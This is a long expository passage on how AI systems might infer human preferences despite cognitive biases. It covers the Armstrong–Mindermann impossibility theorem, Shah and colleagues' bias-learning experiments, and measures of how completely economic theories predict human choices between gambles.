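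An earlier method, *KTO* (Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2024), bases its training objective on prospect theory, which describes a known pattern of human choice. It learns from single answers marked good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs of answers. It values each answer relative to a reference point, and developers can give good and bad answers different weights, much as prospect theory does with gains and losses. KTO trains the model to produce answers that a person with these attitudes to gains and losses would value, but it doesn't determine whether loss aversion is a mistake.

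More recent work tries to correct for raters' errors. Horter and colleagues' 2026 method keeps the Boltzmann formula but lowers β, the rater's assumed reliability, for comparisons that look biased.

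## Learning the biases from behaviour alone: an impossibility proof and an experiment with added assumptions

A program that works from a fixed set of biases can find only the ones its designers included. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a program without such a set cannot learn how people go wrong from behaviour alone, however much of it the program sees. Shah and colleagues then added assumptions that get around the proof and measured how well a program could learn the biases of simulated people.

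### Why behaviour does not separate wants from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann write R for a person's reward function, p for the planner and π for the resulting policy (the person's action in every situation), so that

p(R) = π.

The impossibility proof assumes that the observer knows the person's whole policy and exactly how the environment works, so it can already predict everything the person will do. The observer only has to work out which planner and which reward function produced the policy.

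The theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into π. The proof is one line, because the planner can ignore its input and always output π.

Suppose the student who starts his papers too late can start each one either four or six weeks ahead, and always chooses four. He prefers one of the two starting times, and a planner specifies which one he would choose under each preference, so there are only four possible planners.

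| Planner | If he prefers four weeks | If he prefers six weeks | Preference that fits what he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Starts at four | Starts at six | Four weeks |
| Contrary | Starts at six | Starts at four | Six weeks |
| Always four | Starts at four | Starts at four | Either |
| Always six | Starts at six | Starts at six | Neither |

Four combinations of planner and preference fit the behaviour, and in two of them the student prefers six weeks. An observer who starts with all eight combinations equally likely puts the chance that he prefers six weeks at 50%, and seeing a hundred papers doesn't change that. The "always four" planner also fits the behaviour if the student has no preference.

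Watching people in more varied situations usually helps with inverse reinforcement learning. If a rational person's behaviour in one environment fits several reward functions, their behaviour in other environments can rule most of them out. It does not help here. Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner, −p, as the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with the opposite one. It follows that

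(−p)(−R) = p(R).

Every explanation therefore has an opposite that predicts the same action in every environment. For example, someone who competently pursues R behaves exactly like someone who wants the opposite of R and always chooses the worst action for achieving it.

Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from Everitt and colleagues (2017) to show that, whatever a system meant to help someone does, some reward function would make its loss at least half the largest possible loss. In the example, an assistant that chose the student's starting date by tossing a coin would on average incur half the largest possible loss, whichever date he prefers. Any other rule would do worse for one of the two preferences.

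### Why the simplest explanation is no better

Scientists often choose the simpler of two theories that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't work here either, even though the contrary student looks contrived. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing being measured.

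No explanation can be much shorter than the policy it explains, because adding a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward function produces the policy. An equally short addition turns the policy into an explanation. The explanation could be that the person wants nothing and simply follows the policy, that the person wants to do exactly what the policy prescribes in each situation and does it, or that the person wants to avoid doing what the policy prescribes and always acts against that wish. Armstrong and Mindermann call these three explanations degenerate, and all of them are about as short as an explanation can be.

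Suppose, for example, that the shortest description of a person's policy takes 1,000 bits, and the instruction to apply a planner to a reward function takes 10. Then no explanation can be shorter than 990 bits. If presenting the policy as a habit takes 20 bits, the habit explanation needs at most 1,020 bits, which is within 30 bits of the shortest possible.

Attributing wants to a person makes her behaviour easier to describe, but it shortens the description of her policy as well. "She is going to the café" is much shorter than a list of every turn she takes, so the shortest program for her policy may well contain a goal and a way of pursuing it. In the degenerate explanation, that whole program, including the goal, is labelled a habit.

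Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge one gap in the argument. They conjecture, but don't prove, that the explanation we would accept as reasonable is longer than the degenerate ones. A proof would need a formal definition of "reasonable", which would already solve most of the problem. They argue that a reasonable explanation has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are, and the policy doesn't contain this information. For anchoring, the explanation would have to cover why the bias seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, both between and within cultures, so the explanation would have to include a choice between their views. If this extra information brought the reasonable explanation to 1,100 bits in the example, a simplicity rule that halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit would favour the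 habit by at least 2^80 to 1.

Even if the conjecture is false, a person's true reward function and its exact opposite are still about equally simple, because reversing both the planner and the reward function adds only a few bits to the description.

A program's length also depends on the language it is written in. Someone could design a language in which the true explanation has a one-character name, but they would have to know that explanation first. Armstrong and Mindermann also tried measures of simplicity that count running time, but these did not rule out the degenerate explanations. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three degenerate explanations above, but other bad explanations can divide the complexity between the two in any proportion.

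### What the proof leaves open

Under the theorem, a catalogue learned from behaviour alone could still in principle be predictively complete, because all the competing explanations predict the same actions. But behaviour alone cannot distinguish a mistake from a preference.

Asking people what they want does not solve the problem by itself, because their answers are also behaviour. An observer who relies on the answers assumes that people know what they want and report it honestly. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that even the order of the questions can change people's accounts of their own values.

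Yet people judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few of them, combined with enough data, would be enough to tell wants from mistakes.

Psychologists have always relied on such assumptions. In the hospital problem, Tversky and Kahneman assumed that the students wanted to give the right answer, and few would object to that. A researcher who calls a refused coin flip a mistake has to assume that the person wants the highest average payoff, and the two sides in the dispute over loss aversion disagree about that assumption.

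Another possibility is to look inside the person. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a strong hand, but Bob is betting confidently, and she calls. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have judged from his confidence that she probably will. Her call fits either of these opposite aims. If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But this works only if the variables in the code mean what their names suggest, and nobody has labelled the variables in a human brain.

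The theory that biases are the best use of limited thinking could also supply the missing information, since it predicts which planners people should have. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this extremely difficult in practice. If our planners are supposed to have been optimal in our ancestors' environment, then our goals must be roughly those of evolution, which they think is certainly false.

Paul Christiano had already made a related argument, without a proof, in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). He imagined an observer with unlimited computing power and a table of everything a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer's task was to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano thought even this "easy" problem was wide open.

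Christiano argued that a more accurate model of a human expert always helps a system match the expert, but isn't enough for the system to do better. A perfectly accurate model would reproduce the expert's errors too. To do better, the system needs to know which parts of the expert's behaviour to discard, and it can't learn this just by making the model more accurate. Christiano doubted that writing down people's errors would be any easier than writing down a complete model of human behaviour.

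He made an exception for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, where people are roughly rational and a simple model of error is good enough. He did not expect the same approach to work for designing a city. This is fairly encouraging for a catalogue that covers particular tasks, but discouraging for one meant to cover people in general.

### Two assumptions that get around the proof

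Shah and colleagues began by assuming that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This is not enough to identify the person's biases, because someone who had the opposite goals and planned to defeat them would behave identically, and would also plan in the same way in every task. The researchers therefore also assumed either that the observer knows what the person wants in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

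We can try both on the student. Suppose the observer knows that the student preferred six weeks for one paper and four weeks for another, and that he started both at four. Only the "always four" planner fits, so the observer has identified the bias exactly. But this planner ignores the student's preference, so the observer can't infer what he wants from when he starts the next paper. If the student had been contrary instead, the observer could have inferred his preference exactly from each later start. How much it helps to know a bias therefore depends on whether the person's wants still affect their actions.

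Suppose instead that the observer gives the rational planner a probability of 90% and divides the rest equally among the other three. After seeing a four-week start, it gives a 93% chance that the student prefers four weeks. It would be right about most people, but it is wrong about this student, whose bias is strong enough to reverse his choice.

### How the program learned to plan

Shah and colleagues represented the planner as a value iteration network. Value iteration is a standard way to find the best route across a grid. It gives every square a value, then repeatedly recalculates each value from the square's reward and its neighbours' values. The network repeats a similar calculation ten times, but it learns the numbers used in the calculation from data, so it can also learn to make the same planning mistakes as a particular person.

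The network is differentiable, meaning that the program can calculate how a small change in any number would change the predicted actions. It can therefore adjust the planner alone, the rewards alone, or both together until the predictions fit.

The tasks were random 14-by-14 grids with walls and seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty. A simulated person could move in four directions or stay put, and each move had some chance of slipping sideways. There were twelve of these people. One planned optimally and five had a bias:

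- The naive discounter gave in to small rewards on the way to larger ones.
- The sophisticated discounter took longer and riskier routes to avoid such temptations.
- The myopic planner looked only a few steps ahead.
- The overconfident planner underestimated the chance of slipping and walked close to penalties.
- The underconfident planner overestimated it and made long detours.

The other six were noisy versions of these, who chose according to the Boltzmann formula.

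Algorithm 1 trained the planner on 7,000 grids for which it had both the person's policy and the rewards, then held the planner fixed and inferred the rewards on 1,000 other grids.

Algorithm 2 had no known rewards to learn from and assumed that the person was close to optimal. The program first simulated an optimal agent on 7,000 grids and trained the planner to imitate it. It then used this planner to make a first estimate of the rewards behind the person's behaviour on 8,000 grids. Finally, it adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit that behaviour better. The assumption of near-optimality affected only the starting point for this adjustment.

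For comparison, Shah and colleagues trained the same kind of network to imitate an optimal or a Boltzmann-rational agent and did not let it adapt. They scored each method by planning optimally with the rewards it inferred and measuring how much of the maximum true reward the plan earned.

### What the program learned

Shah and colleagues report the overall averages below. The other two columns show averages of their results for the six people without noise and the six with it.

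| Method | Without noise | With noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume optimality | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Assume noisy rationality | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Algorithm 1 (some rewards known) | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Algorithm 2 (near-optimal start) | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Algorithm 2 without that start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

On average, learning the planner worked better than either fixed assumption. But for people without noise, it did hardly better than assuming they were optimal, although five of the six were biased. Shah and colleagues suggest that a biased person who eventually reaches the best square still shows the program where it is, and that the program can then get a nearly perfect score by going there and staying. The score is therefore weak evidence that the program learned the bias, or how much the person valued the other six squares.

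Most of the benefit came from learning how noisy people were. A designer who knew only which people were noisy, and assumed noisy rationality for them and optimality for the rest, would average 85.7%, less than a point below Algorithm 2 and about 4 points below Algorithm 1. Nearly all of that 4-point gap comes from the two noisy discounters, on whom Algorithm 1 scored over 98% and the assumption of noisy rationality scored about 76%. So learning a systematic bias can help a lot, though it seldom did in this experiment.

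The last row illustrates the impossibility proof. Without the near-optimal start, the program found planners and rewards that fitted each other, but the rewards were useless to any other planner. Yet this version predicted behaviour best. When Shah and colleagues moved the walls and kept the rewards, it predicted 72.4% of the optimal person's actions, compared with 63.6% for the full Algorithm 2. (Several actions are often equally good, so even an excellent model would miss many.) Choosing between the two versions by predictive accuracy would therefore have meant picking the one that earned 2.6% of the reward.

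### The cost of an approximate planner

Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from using an approximate planner "dwarfed" the benefit of learning biases. To measure this loss, they replaced the network with a nearly exact version of value iteration. On the optimal person, this planner earned 98.1% of the reward, and Algorithm 1 earned 86.9%. Their text gives 86.2% for Algorithm 2, but their full results list that figure for a variant that adjusts the planner and the rewards in turn. They define Algorithm 2 as joint training with the near-optimal start, which earned 88.5%. The approximation therefore reduced the reward by about 10 percentage points.

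That is a real drawback, but "dwarfed" is too strong for the results as a whole. The exact planner scored only 8.7% on both the noisy optimal person and the noisy overconfident one. It averaged 71.9% over all twelve, well below both learning algorithms and below the approximate network that assumed noisy rationality. A fairer test would have given the exact planner the right amount of noise as well, but Shah and colleagues report no such test.

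The paper's conclusion holds for people without noise. On them, the exact planner averaged 95.8%, 9 points more than the network that assumed optimality. Learning their biases added less than half a point.

The experiment also made learning easier than it would be with real people. Each simulated person had at most one bias, and the program received data on what they would do on every square of thousands of grids. The experiment assumed that people plan in the same way across tasks, which Shah and colleagues call a strong assumption because people may have separate heuristics for separate tasks. Like Chan and colleagues, they used only simulated people so that they could score the results.

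### Later methods and human data

In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) drop the planner and train a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using examples where the rewards are known. They report nearly the highest possible score on Shah and colleagues' test, and good results on simulated robot tasks where the earlier method could not run. They also prove that, with enough data, no method would do better on average, provided people later behave as they did in training.

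This suggests that the approximate planner was a limitation of the 2019 network and that a program can work without one. But a network of this kind has no separate model of how the person plans, so it produces no catalogue. If a person's biases changed, the developers would have no entry to revise and would have to collect new examples of behaviour with known rewards.

Researchers have used human data for smaller versions of the problem. Schwarzer and colleagues cite several studies from 2018 to 2023 in which people performed tasks with known rewards and the researchers estimated a few features of people's decision-making, such as their β or their beliefs about how the environment would respond. A 2017 study estimated drivers' skill by assuming that they did not want to hit obstacles. These methods measure particular entries in a catalogue, which is much easier than learning a whole planner.

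Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, took the rewards as given and tried to estimate biases in attention. In their model, a driver notices only some of the objects on the road. Noticing an object improves the driver's plan but takes effort, which subtracts 1 point from the reward. A bias makes the driver more or less likely to notice objects of a certain type. Suppose a driver who overlooks a traffic cone will certainly hit it and lose 10 points. Noticing the cone is then worth 9 points after subtracting the effort. A bias of −10 against noticing cones lowers this to −1, and the model's formula then gives the driver only a 27% chance of noticing the cone. A driver who hits a parked car loses 100 points and the chance of reaching the goal, so a bias of −10 against noticing parked cars makes practically no difference.

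The results followed this pattern when Banerjee and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 simulated drivers with different combinations of three biases. The method recovered the bias about cones more accurately than the one about parked cars, because drivers nearly always noticed the cars anyway. A catalogue built from ordinary behaviour would therefore contain little information about biases that high stakes usually suppress. The researchers later used real road scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo, but the drivers were still simulated.

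Two papers from May 2026 address other parts of the problem. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* uses the behaviour of several imperfect people to infer a set of possible reward functions rather than a single one. By Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, the method can rule out reward functions only if it assumes a limit on how imperfect the people are. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* notes that earlier methods for learning people's errors assume that a person's policy never changes. If the student starts his fourth paper earlier after missing three deadlines, a program that assumes a fixed policy could mistake the change for a new preference or for noise.

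### What people would choose on reflection

If behaviour can't supply the missing information, people's considered judgement might. Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, propose that algorithms should help people make the choice they would make if they had thought carefully about all the information available at the time. They define a person's error as

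error = actual choice − considered choice,

and point out that familiar approaches make strong assumptions about it. Economists who trust people's choices assume that it is close to zero. Policymakers who enrol everyone in a pension plan by default assume that it has the same sign for everybody, or at least for most people. Recommender systems assume that it averages out to zero among similar people.

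The savings programme Save More Tomorrow illustrates the alternative. Of the employees who discussed their finances with an adviser before deciding, 28% raised their contributions at once, 56% arranged to raise them at their next pay rise, and 16% left them unchanged. The catalogue entry "people save too little" would have been a poor guide to what that 16% wanted.

To tell whether someone has reached a considered choice, Ludwig and colleagues suggest presenting the decision in new ways and adding arguments for other options. If the choice doesn't change, that is some evidence that it is considered. They call the test imperfect, and it can mislead whether the choice stays the same or changes. The student who is certain that a paper takes two weeks may stick to his late start however the decision is described, and someone with good reasons on both sides may switch after every argument. Armstrong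 and Mindermann cite a 1974 study in which people sometimes changed their minds about which answer to a gambling problem was rational after reading arguments for one of them. The considered choice may therefore depend on which arguments people hear.

Ludwig and colleagues also want algorithms that can infer from behaviour what people would choose on reflection. They say this requires more precise models of bias than behavioural economics now has. For the gambler's fallacy, a system would need to know how much each further case in a streak of the same kind shifts a person's next judgement, but most published findings give only the direction of the shift.

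### Tests for choices that could be better

Bernheim and colleagues, whose experiments weakened the case that risk aversion is a mistake, mainly wanted to evaluate tests for mistakes, and they compared three. They call a choice improvable if someone who had the same information, fully knew the chooser's objectives and could always find the best option would have chosen differently. A system could discard the choices that a test flags and infer what people want from the rest.

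One test checks whether people understand their options by asking them to fill in a table of chances and payments. In the risk-free tasks, where one option was worth more, people chose correctly 97% of the time when their tables were right and 65% when they were wrong. But the test missed about a quarter of the wrong choices. Some people seem to have filled in the table correctly and then avoided the option that needed a calculation because they didn't trust their arithmetic. The test may miss more in real gambles. A few people chose the gamble when the safe option was worth $1 more on average, but chose the safe option when it was worth $1 less. The test flagged only 25% of these reversals.

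Another test asks people how confident they are in a choice. Bernheim and colleagues treated confidence below 50 out of 100 as a sign of a mistake. People had chosen the safe option in 43% of the suspect gambles and 78% of the others, so risky choices were more likely than safe ones to count as mistakes.

Oprea's study of mirrors used pattern matching, which means checking whether the same behaviour appears in tasks without risk. People chose the "safe" option 64% of the time in the riskless tasks, compared with 76% in real gambles, so by this test avoiding risks is the mistake.

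At least one of these two tests must be misleading, and Bernheim and colleagues found problems with both. People often report low confidence because a gamble might turn out badly, rather than because they think they chose badly. Most of the match between the two kinds of task reflects the confusion about risk that weakened Oprea's case. The check on understanding is the most reliable of the three, but it can detect only misunderstandings that the researchers thought to ask about, a limitation it shares with a fixed set of biases.

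It also cannot show that someone's objectives are wrong. Bernheim and colleagues give the example of people who drink a lot of sugary drinks. A researcher could show that they have false beliefs about the health risks, or that they care about their health but didn't think of it when choosing the drinks. But if they know all the consequences and still think the drinks are worth it, no further fact would prove them mistaken.

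The student is an easier case, because his error is a false belief. An assistant could ask how long he expects the paper to take, compare his answer with how long his earlier papers took, and show him the difference. If he then starts six weeks ahead, the late starts were probably a mistake. If he accepts the longer estimate and still starts only four weeks ahead, he may prefer to start late, or he may be putting the work off. The assistant would need another assumption to tell which.

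## Thirteen thousand gambles: measuring how much of behaviour the known theories miss

A researcher can measure how well a theory predicts people's choices without knowing what those people want. It is therefore much easier to measure a model's predictive completeness, the share of predictable behaviour it captures, than to establish whether a catalogue can separate mistakes from preferences. A low score shows that the known theories of choice miss some predictable behaviour, but it doesn't show what that behaviour is or whether it is a mistake.

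### The measure

Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, define the measure as

completeness = (naive error − model's error) / (naive error − best achievable error).

The naive error comes from a crude rule, such as guessing at random. The best achievable error is what remains when the recorded information is used as well as possible. Suppose the naive error is 0.10, the model's error is 0.04 and the best achievable error is 0.02. The model has removed 0.06 of the 0.08 that any model could remove, so it is 75% complete. Measured against perfect prediction, it would seem to have removed only 60% of the error.

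The best achievable error is hard to find. If many people have faced the same problem, researchers can estimate this error with a lookup table, which records the average response to each problem and predicts that average for the next person. With enough responses, no theory that uses only the description of the problem can predict better. Fudenberg and colleagues fitted every model to nine tenths of the data and tested it on the remaining tenth, repeating this until each tenth had been the test set, so that memorising answers would not improve a model's score.

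They applied the measure to three kinds of behaviour:

| What the model predicts | Naive error | Theory's error | Best achievable error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The certain sum a person considers equal to a gamble | 103.81 | 68.43 | 65.58 | 92% |
| A player's action in games without a clearly inferior option | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 68% |
| The same, in games where cooperation would pay much more | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 68% |
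| The same, in games where one action has by far the best average payoff | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 97% |
| The last of eight made-up coin flips | 0.25 | 0.2492 | 0.2441 | 14% |

The theory for gambles was prospect theory, fitted to 179 Zurich students' answers about 50 gambles with two outcomes each. For games, it was the cognitive hierarchy model, in which some players choose at random, some choose the best reply to random play, and others reply to a mixture of these simpler players. For coin flips, it was Matthew Rabin and Dimitri Vayanos's formal version of the gambler's fallacy, in which people making up a sequence of flips tend to make each one differ from the recent ones.

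### Why the scores differ so much

The theory scores only 14% because it misses most of the small pattern in people's made-up coin flips. People were trying to imitate a fair coin, so even the best possible forecast cuts the error by only 2.4%, but the formula already allows for that. Fudenberg and colleagues showed how much the theory misses by building a lookup table that recorded only how many of the first seven flips were heads. The table captured 59% of the predictable variation, more than four times as much as the theory.

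A catalogue could therefore list the gambler's fallacy, give its direction correctly, and still miss most of what is predictable about these sequences. In an earlier version of the project, *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?*, Kleinberg, Liang and Mullainathan (2017) put the share that the theories capture at about 15%. They found that the theories did about as well, relative to a machine-learning benchmark, in several field settings.

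The scores for games depend on which games the researchers included. When one action is far better on average than the others, most people choose it, and a model that assumes roughly this is nearly complete for these games. The model does worse in games where players would gain by cooperating, perhaps because it assumes players don't care about their joint payoff, though Fudenberg and colleagues leave the explanation open.

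A model's completeness also depends on what it is used to predict. In *How Flexible Is That Functional Form?*, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang used the cognitive hierarchy model to predict the share of players choosing each action, instead of one player's action, in 466 similar games. It was only 44% complete. A simpler model, in which everyone responds as if the others play at random but makes random errors according to the Boltzmann formula, was 73% complete. Adding more sophisticated players to that model raised its completeness by 0.2 percentage points.

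### Theories that can fit almost anything

Prospect theory's 92% is a high score, but a theory can also score well because it is flexible, just as a list with both optimism bias and pessimism bias can fit any mistaken forecast.

Fudenberg, Gao and Liang measure this flexibility with made-up data. They generated random valuations for 25 gambles over gains, requiring only that each valuation lie between the gamble's two prizes and that a clearly better gamble get a higher one. They then fitted the theory to each made-up data set and calculated

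restrictiveness = theory's average error on the made-up data / naive rule's average error on the same data.

A theory with a restrictiveness of 0 can fit any data. One with a restrictiveness of 1 fits random data no better than the naive rule does, so if it fits real data well, it captures something specific about people.

| Theory | Task | Restrictiveness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory | Valuing 25 gambles | 0.28 | 95% |
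| Disappointment aversion | Valuing the same gambles | 0.47 | 27% |
| Cognitive hierarchy | Shares of players choosing each action | 0.99 | 44% |
| Reply to random play, with random errors | The same | 0.97 | 73% |

Disappointment aversion is a rival theory in which people especially dislike outcomes worse than the gamble's certainty equivalent. It rules out more behaviour than prospect theory does, including some things people actually do. Prospect theory would have fitted most other sensible patterns fairly well too, so its 95% is less impressive than it looks. The 73% for games is in one respect stronger evidence, because that model could have fitted hardly anything else.

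Prospect theory is harder to satisfy when gambles have more outcomes. Its restrictiveness rises to 0.57 for a set of three-outcome gambles and 0.83 for a set of six-outcome gambles, so a good fit to these sets would be stronger evidence for the theory.

The two measures can also show which parts of a theory are worth keeping. In prospect theory, one parameter sets how strongly the probability-weighting curve bends, and another sets how high it lies. Adding the bend parameter raised completeness a lot and reduced restrictiveness only a little, while adding the height parameter raised completeness slightly and reduced restrictiveness a lot. An AI system could test a proposed catalogue entry the same way, by measuring how much real behaviour it explains and how much imaginary behaviour it would have explained equally well.

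Completeness scores usually come from theories that researchers have fitted to similar choices by the same people. A system meeting someone new may have only the parameter values in its catalogue. In *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, Einsiedler (2026) used the same Zurich data to estimate how much completeness is lost in that situation. Instead of fitting each theory, she drew its parameter values at random from the range that earlier studies support. On gambles over gains, prospect theory kept 66% of its fitted completeness and disappointment aversion kept 3%. Expected utility theory kept 85%, but its fitted completeness was much lower. The published values worked less well for losses than for gains.

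Fixing the values in advance also removed prospect theory's excess flexibility. The theory became about as restrictive as disappointment aversion but was still far more complete. The 66% may understate what a catalogue could achieve, because it is an average over single random draws. With squared errors, averaging the forecasts from many draws never gives a larger error than the average for single draws, and usually gives a smaller one.

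### The choices13k data set

Fifty gambles are too few to show where a theory fails in general. In 2021 Joshua Peterson and colleagues published choices13k, a data set of 13,006 choice problems and more than a million decisions. A computer generated the problems, so they were less likely to all illustrate effects researchers already knew. The participants were 14,711 people in the United States who did small paid tasks on the website Amazon Mechanical Turk.

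*SimBench* (2025), a benchmark that includes the data set, gives a typical problem. Machine A has a 95% chance of paying $26 and a 5% chance of losing $1. Machine B has a 95% chance of paying $21 and a 5% chance of paying $23. Machine A pays $24.65 on average and machine B $21.10, so someone who maximises average payoff chooses A. With the parameters Tversky and Kahneman fitted in 1992, prospect theory values A the same as a guaranteed payment of about $19.60 and B the same as one of about $21.30, so it predicts B. Thousands of such problems can show which theory is right more often and on which kinds of problem each one fails.

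A theory might fail only because researchers gave its value curve or its weighting curve the wrong formula. Peterson and colleagues avoided this by having neural networks learn the curves from the data while keeping the form of each theory:

| Theory | Value of a gamble | What the network may learn |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | sum of probability × amount | Nothing |
| Expected utility | sum of probability × u(amount) | The curve u |
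| Prospect theory | sum of w(probability) × u(amount) | The curves u and w |

The network for expected utility can give u any shape but can't change the probabilities. If it predicts worse than the network for prospect theory, the reason is therefore the lack of probability weighting, not a badly chosen value curve. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, reports that the network for prospect theory was slightly more accurate on new problems and also beat the usual formulas for the weighting curve. But she lists these choices among the tasks where existing theories fall far short of machine learning.

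All three forms in the table value each gamble separately. Peterson and colleagues' best interpretable model dropped this restriction. It had two value curves and two weighting curves, and a network that took both gambles as input set how much each curve was used. Both kinds of curve came from prospect theory, but the model added context, so a 5% chance of losing $1 could count for more beside one alternative than beside another. Walasek and Stewart's estimates of loss aversion had also changed with the gambles on offer.

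Software can also search for the formulas themselves. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) applied symbolic regression, which searches many possible formulas for short ones that predict well, to the choices13k problems with known probabilities. The search rediscovered both expected utility and prospect theory. One formula it found correctly predicted 82.4% of people's preferences, about the same as the neural version of prospect theory (82.33%). The search worked only because the researchers had built the structure of a gamble into it. A leading general-purpose method that received each problem as a plain list of up to 36 numbers had difficulty finding anything meaningful.

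The workers could not lose money on these gambles. They received 10% of the machine's reward as a bonus, or $0 if the reward was negative, so the coin flip that wins $150 or loses $100 would have paid them $15 or nothing. A worker who refused it was avoiding only a minus sign on the screen. An estimate of loss aversion (λ) from such choices should therefore not go into a catalogue as a measure of people's attitude to real losses.

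### Whether a high score travels

A completeness score applies only to the tasks, population and recorded features used to measure it. We already saw with the games how much the score depends on the tasks.

The features can matter almost as much. Fudenberg and colleagues sorted the people in the Zurich data into three groups by how they valued five of the gambles. Knowing someone's group lowered the best achievable error in predicting their other valuations from about 65.6 to 55.5. Measured against the lower figure, the single version of prospect theory that scored 92% would score only about 73%, though this comparison is rough because the two analyses used different test data. Fitting prospect theory to each group separately raised its score to 96%. A theory can therefore look nearly complete because nobody has recorded the information that would expose its errors.

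In some choices13k problems, one gamble is plainly better because it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every amount. Tobias Thomas and colleagues (2024) found that the online workers' choices in these problems were closer to an even split than models trained on laboratory choices predicted. They suspected that the workers' decisions were noisier than those of laboratory participants. When they added a model of such noise to a neural network trained on a laboratory study, the combined model predicted choices13k better than any other model that had not been trained on that dataset.

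Careless answers can raise a flexible model's completeness score. Suppose every careful person picks the better gamble and 20% of the workers click at random. The better gamble then gets 90% of the choices. A theory that assumes everyone is careful predicts 100% and is wrong by 10 points in every such problem, while a neural network can learn to predict 90%. The formula counts this 10-point gap as predictable behaviour that the theory missed, but the gap is predictable only for workers about as careless as these. Random valuations caused a similar problem in the dispute over Oprea's riskless mirrors, where they resembled probability weighting.

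In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews and colleagues (2022) fitted models of how people value two-outcome gambles to data from one setting and used them to predict valuations in another. Two popular black-box algorithms, which make predictions without giving a readable theory, transferred less reliably than the economic models. According to Liang, the algorithms were more accurate within a setting, but the economic models did better when the new setting contained different gambles.

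A random forest shows why. This algorithm divides the gambles in its training data into groups and predicts the average valuation in each group. If the largest prize in that data is $25, it will never predict a valuation above $25 for a new gamble. With Tversky and Kahneman's parameters, prospect theory predicts that people will value a 90% chance of $25 at $17 and a 90% chance of $250 at $170. People may be more cautious with larger sums, so $170 could be too high, but it is a much better guess than $25 or less.

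### Combining theories with machine learning

A system might get the accuracy of machine learning and the reliability of a theory by using both. Researchers have tested this in open competitions to predict people's choices between gambles. Psychological models won the 2015 competition. In a later one with 210 pairs of gambles for training, fairly generic machine-learning models did better than psychological theories, as *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) recounts.

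Many of these combined models build on BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools), a theory Ido Erev and colleagues published in 2017. Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues explain in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019) that the list of known departures from expected utility had grown so long that it was hard to fit them all into one model. BEAST replaces prospect theory's curves with an estimate of each gamble's average payoff, plus the results of a few imagined outcomes, which people draw in four different ways.

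In the choices13k example, machine A pays $3.55 more on average than machine B. A person who imagines ordinary draws and wants to avoid regret also leans toward A, which pays more than B 95% of the time. A person who treats all outcomes as equally likely leans toward B, because $21 and $23 average $22 while −$1 and $26 average $12.50. A pessimist, who looks at the worst outcome, also leans toward B, as does someone who attends to whether the payoff is a gain or a loss. BEAST predicts how people split between A and B by combining these tendencies, so it is a small catalogue with a rule for how the entries interact.

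Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning*, gave BEAST's forecasts to a machine-learning algorithm as one of its inputs. BEAST-GB, the version they published in 2025, uses gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. It predicted choices more accurately than dozens of behavioural models and neural networks trained on large data sets, and it also predicted well in experiments it had not been trained on. BEAST provides a reasonable forecast where data are scarce, and the trees correct that forecast where there are enough data to show that it is wrong.

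Theory can also enter earlier, through the training data. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) studied gambles described in words, for which few human choices were available. It first trained models on 20,000 numerical choices simulated with BEAST, then on the human choices.

These results are good evidence that a catalogue of known tendencies remains useful for prediction even with a lot of data, but weaker evidence that the catalogue is improving. The corrections in BEAST-GB are spread over many small trees and have no names, norms or lists of conditions attached. Plonsky and colleagues did use the model's successes to refine BEAST, but that took further interpretation.

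### Turning the missing part into an entry

Liang describes two cases in which researchers took that step for games. Drew Fudenberg and Liang found that an algorithm predicted people's first moves better than a theory in which everyone chooses the best reply to an opponent who plays at random. In the games where the algorithm was right and the theory was wrong, they noticed that players seemed to avoid risk. For example, one action might pay either $90 or nothing, with a one-in-three chance of the $90 if the opponent plays at random, while another always pays $25. The theory predicts that people will choose the risky action because it pays $30 on average, but many prefer the certain $25. When the researchers added risk aversion to the theory, it predicted the existing data as well as the algorithm did, and it also predicted well in new games.

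The other case was a repeated two-player game in which a player should be hard to predict. A leading theory of how people learn in games was only about 30% complete. Hirasawa and colleagues (2022) examined which inputs their algorithms relied on and found that players divided the available actions into two classes and alternated too much within each class, much as people do when they make up coin flips. A theory with this habit added predicted as well as the best algorithm.

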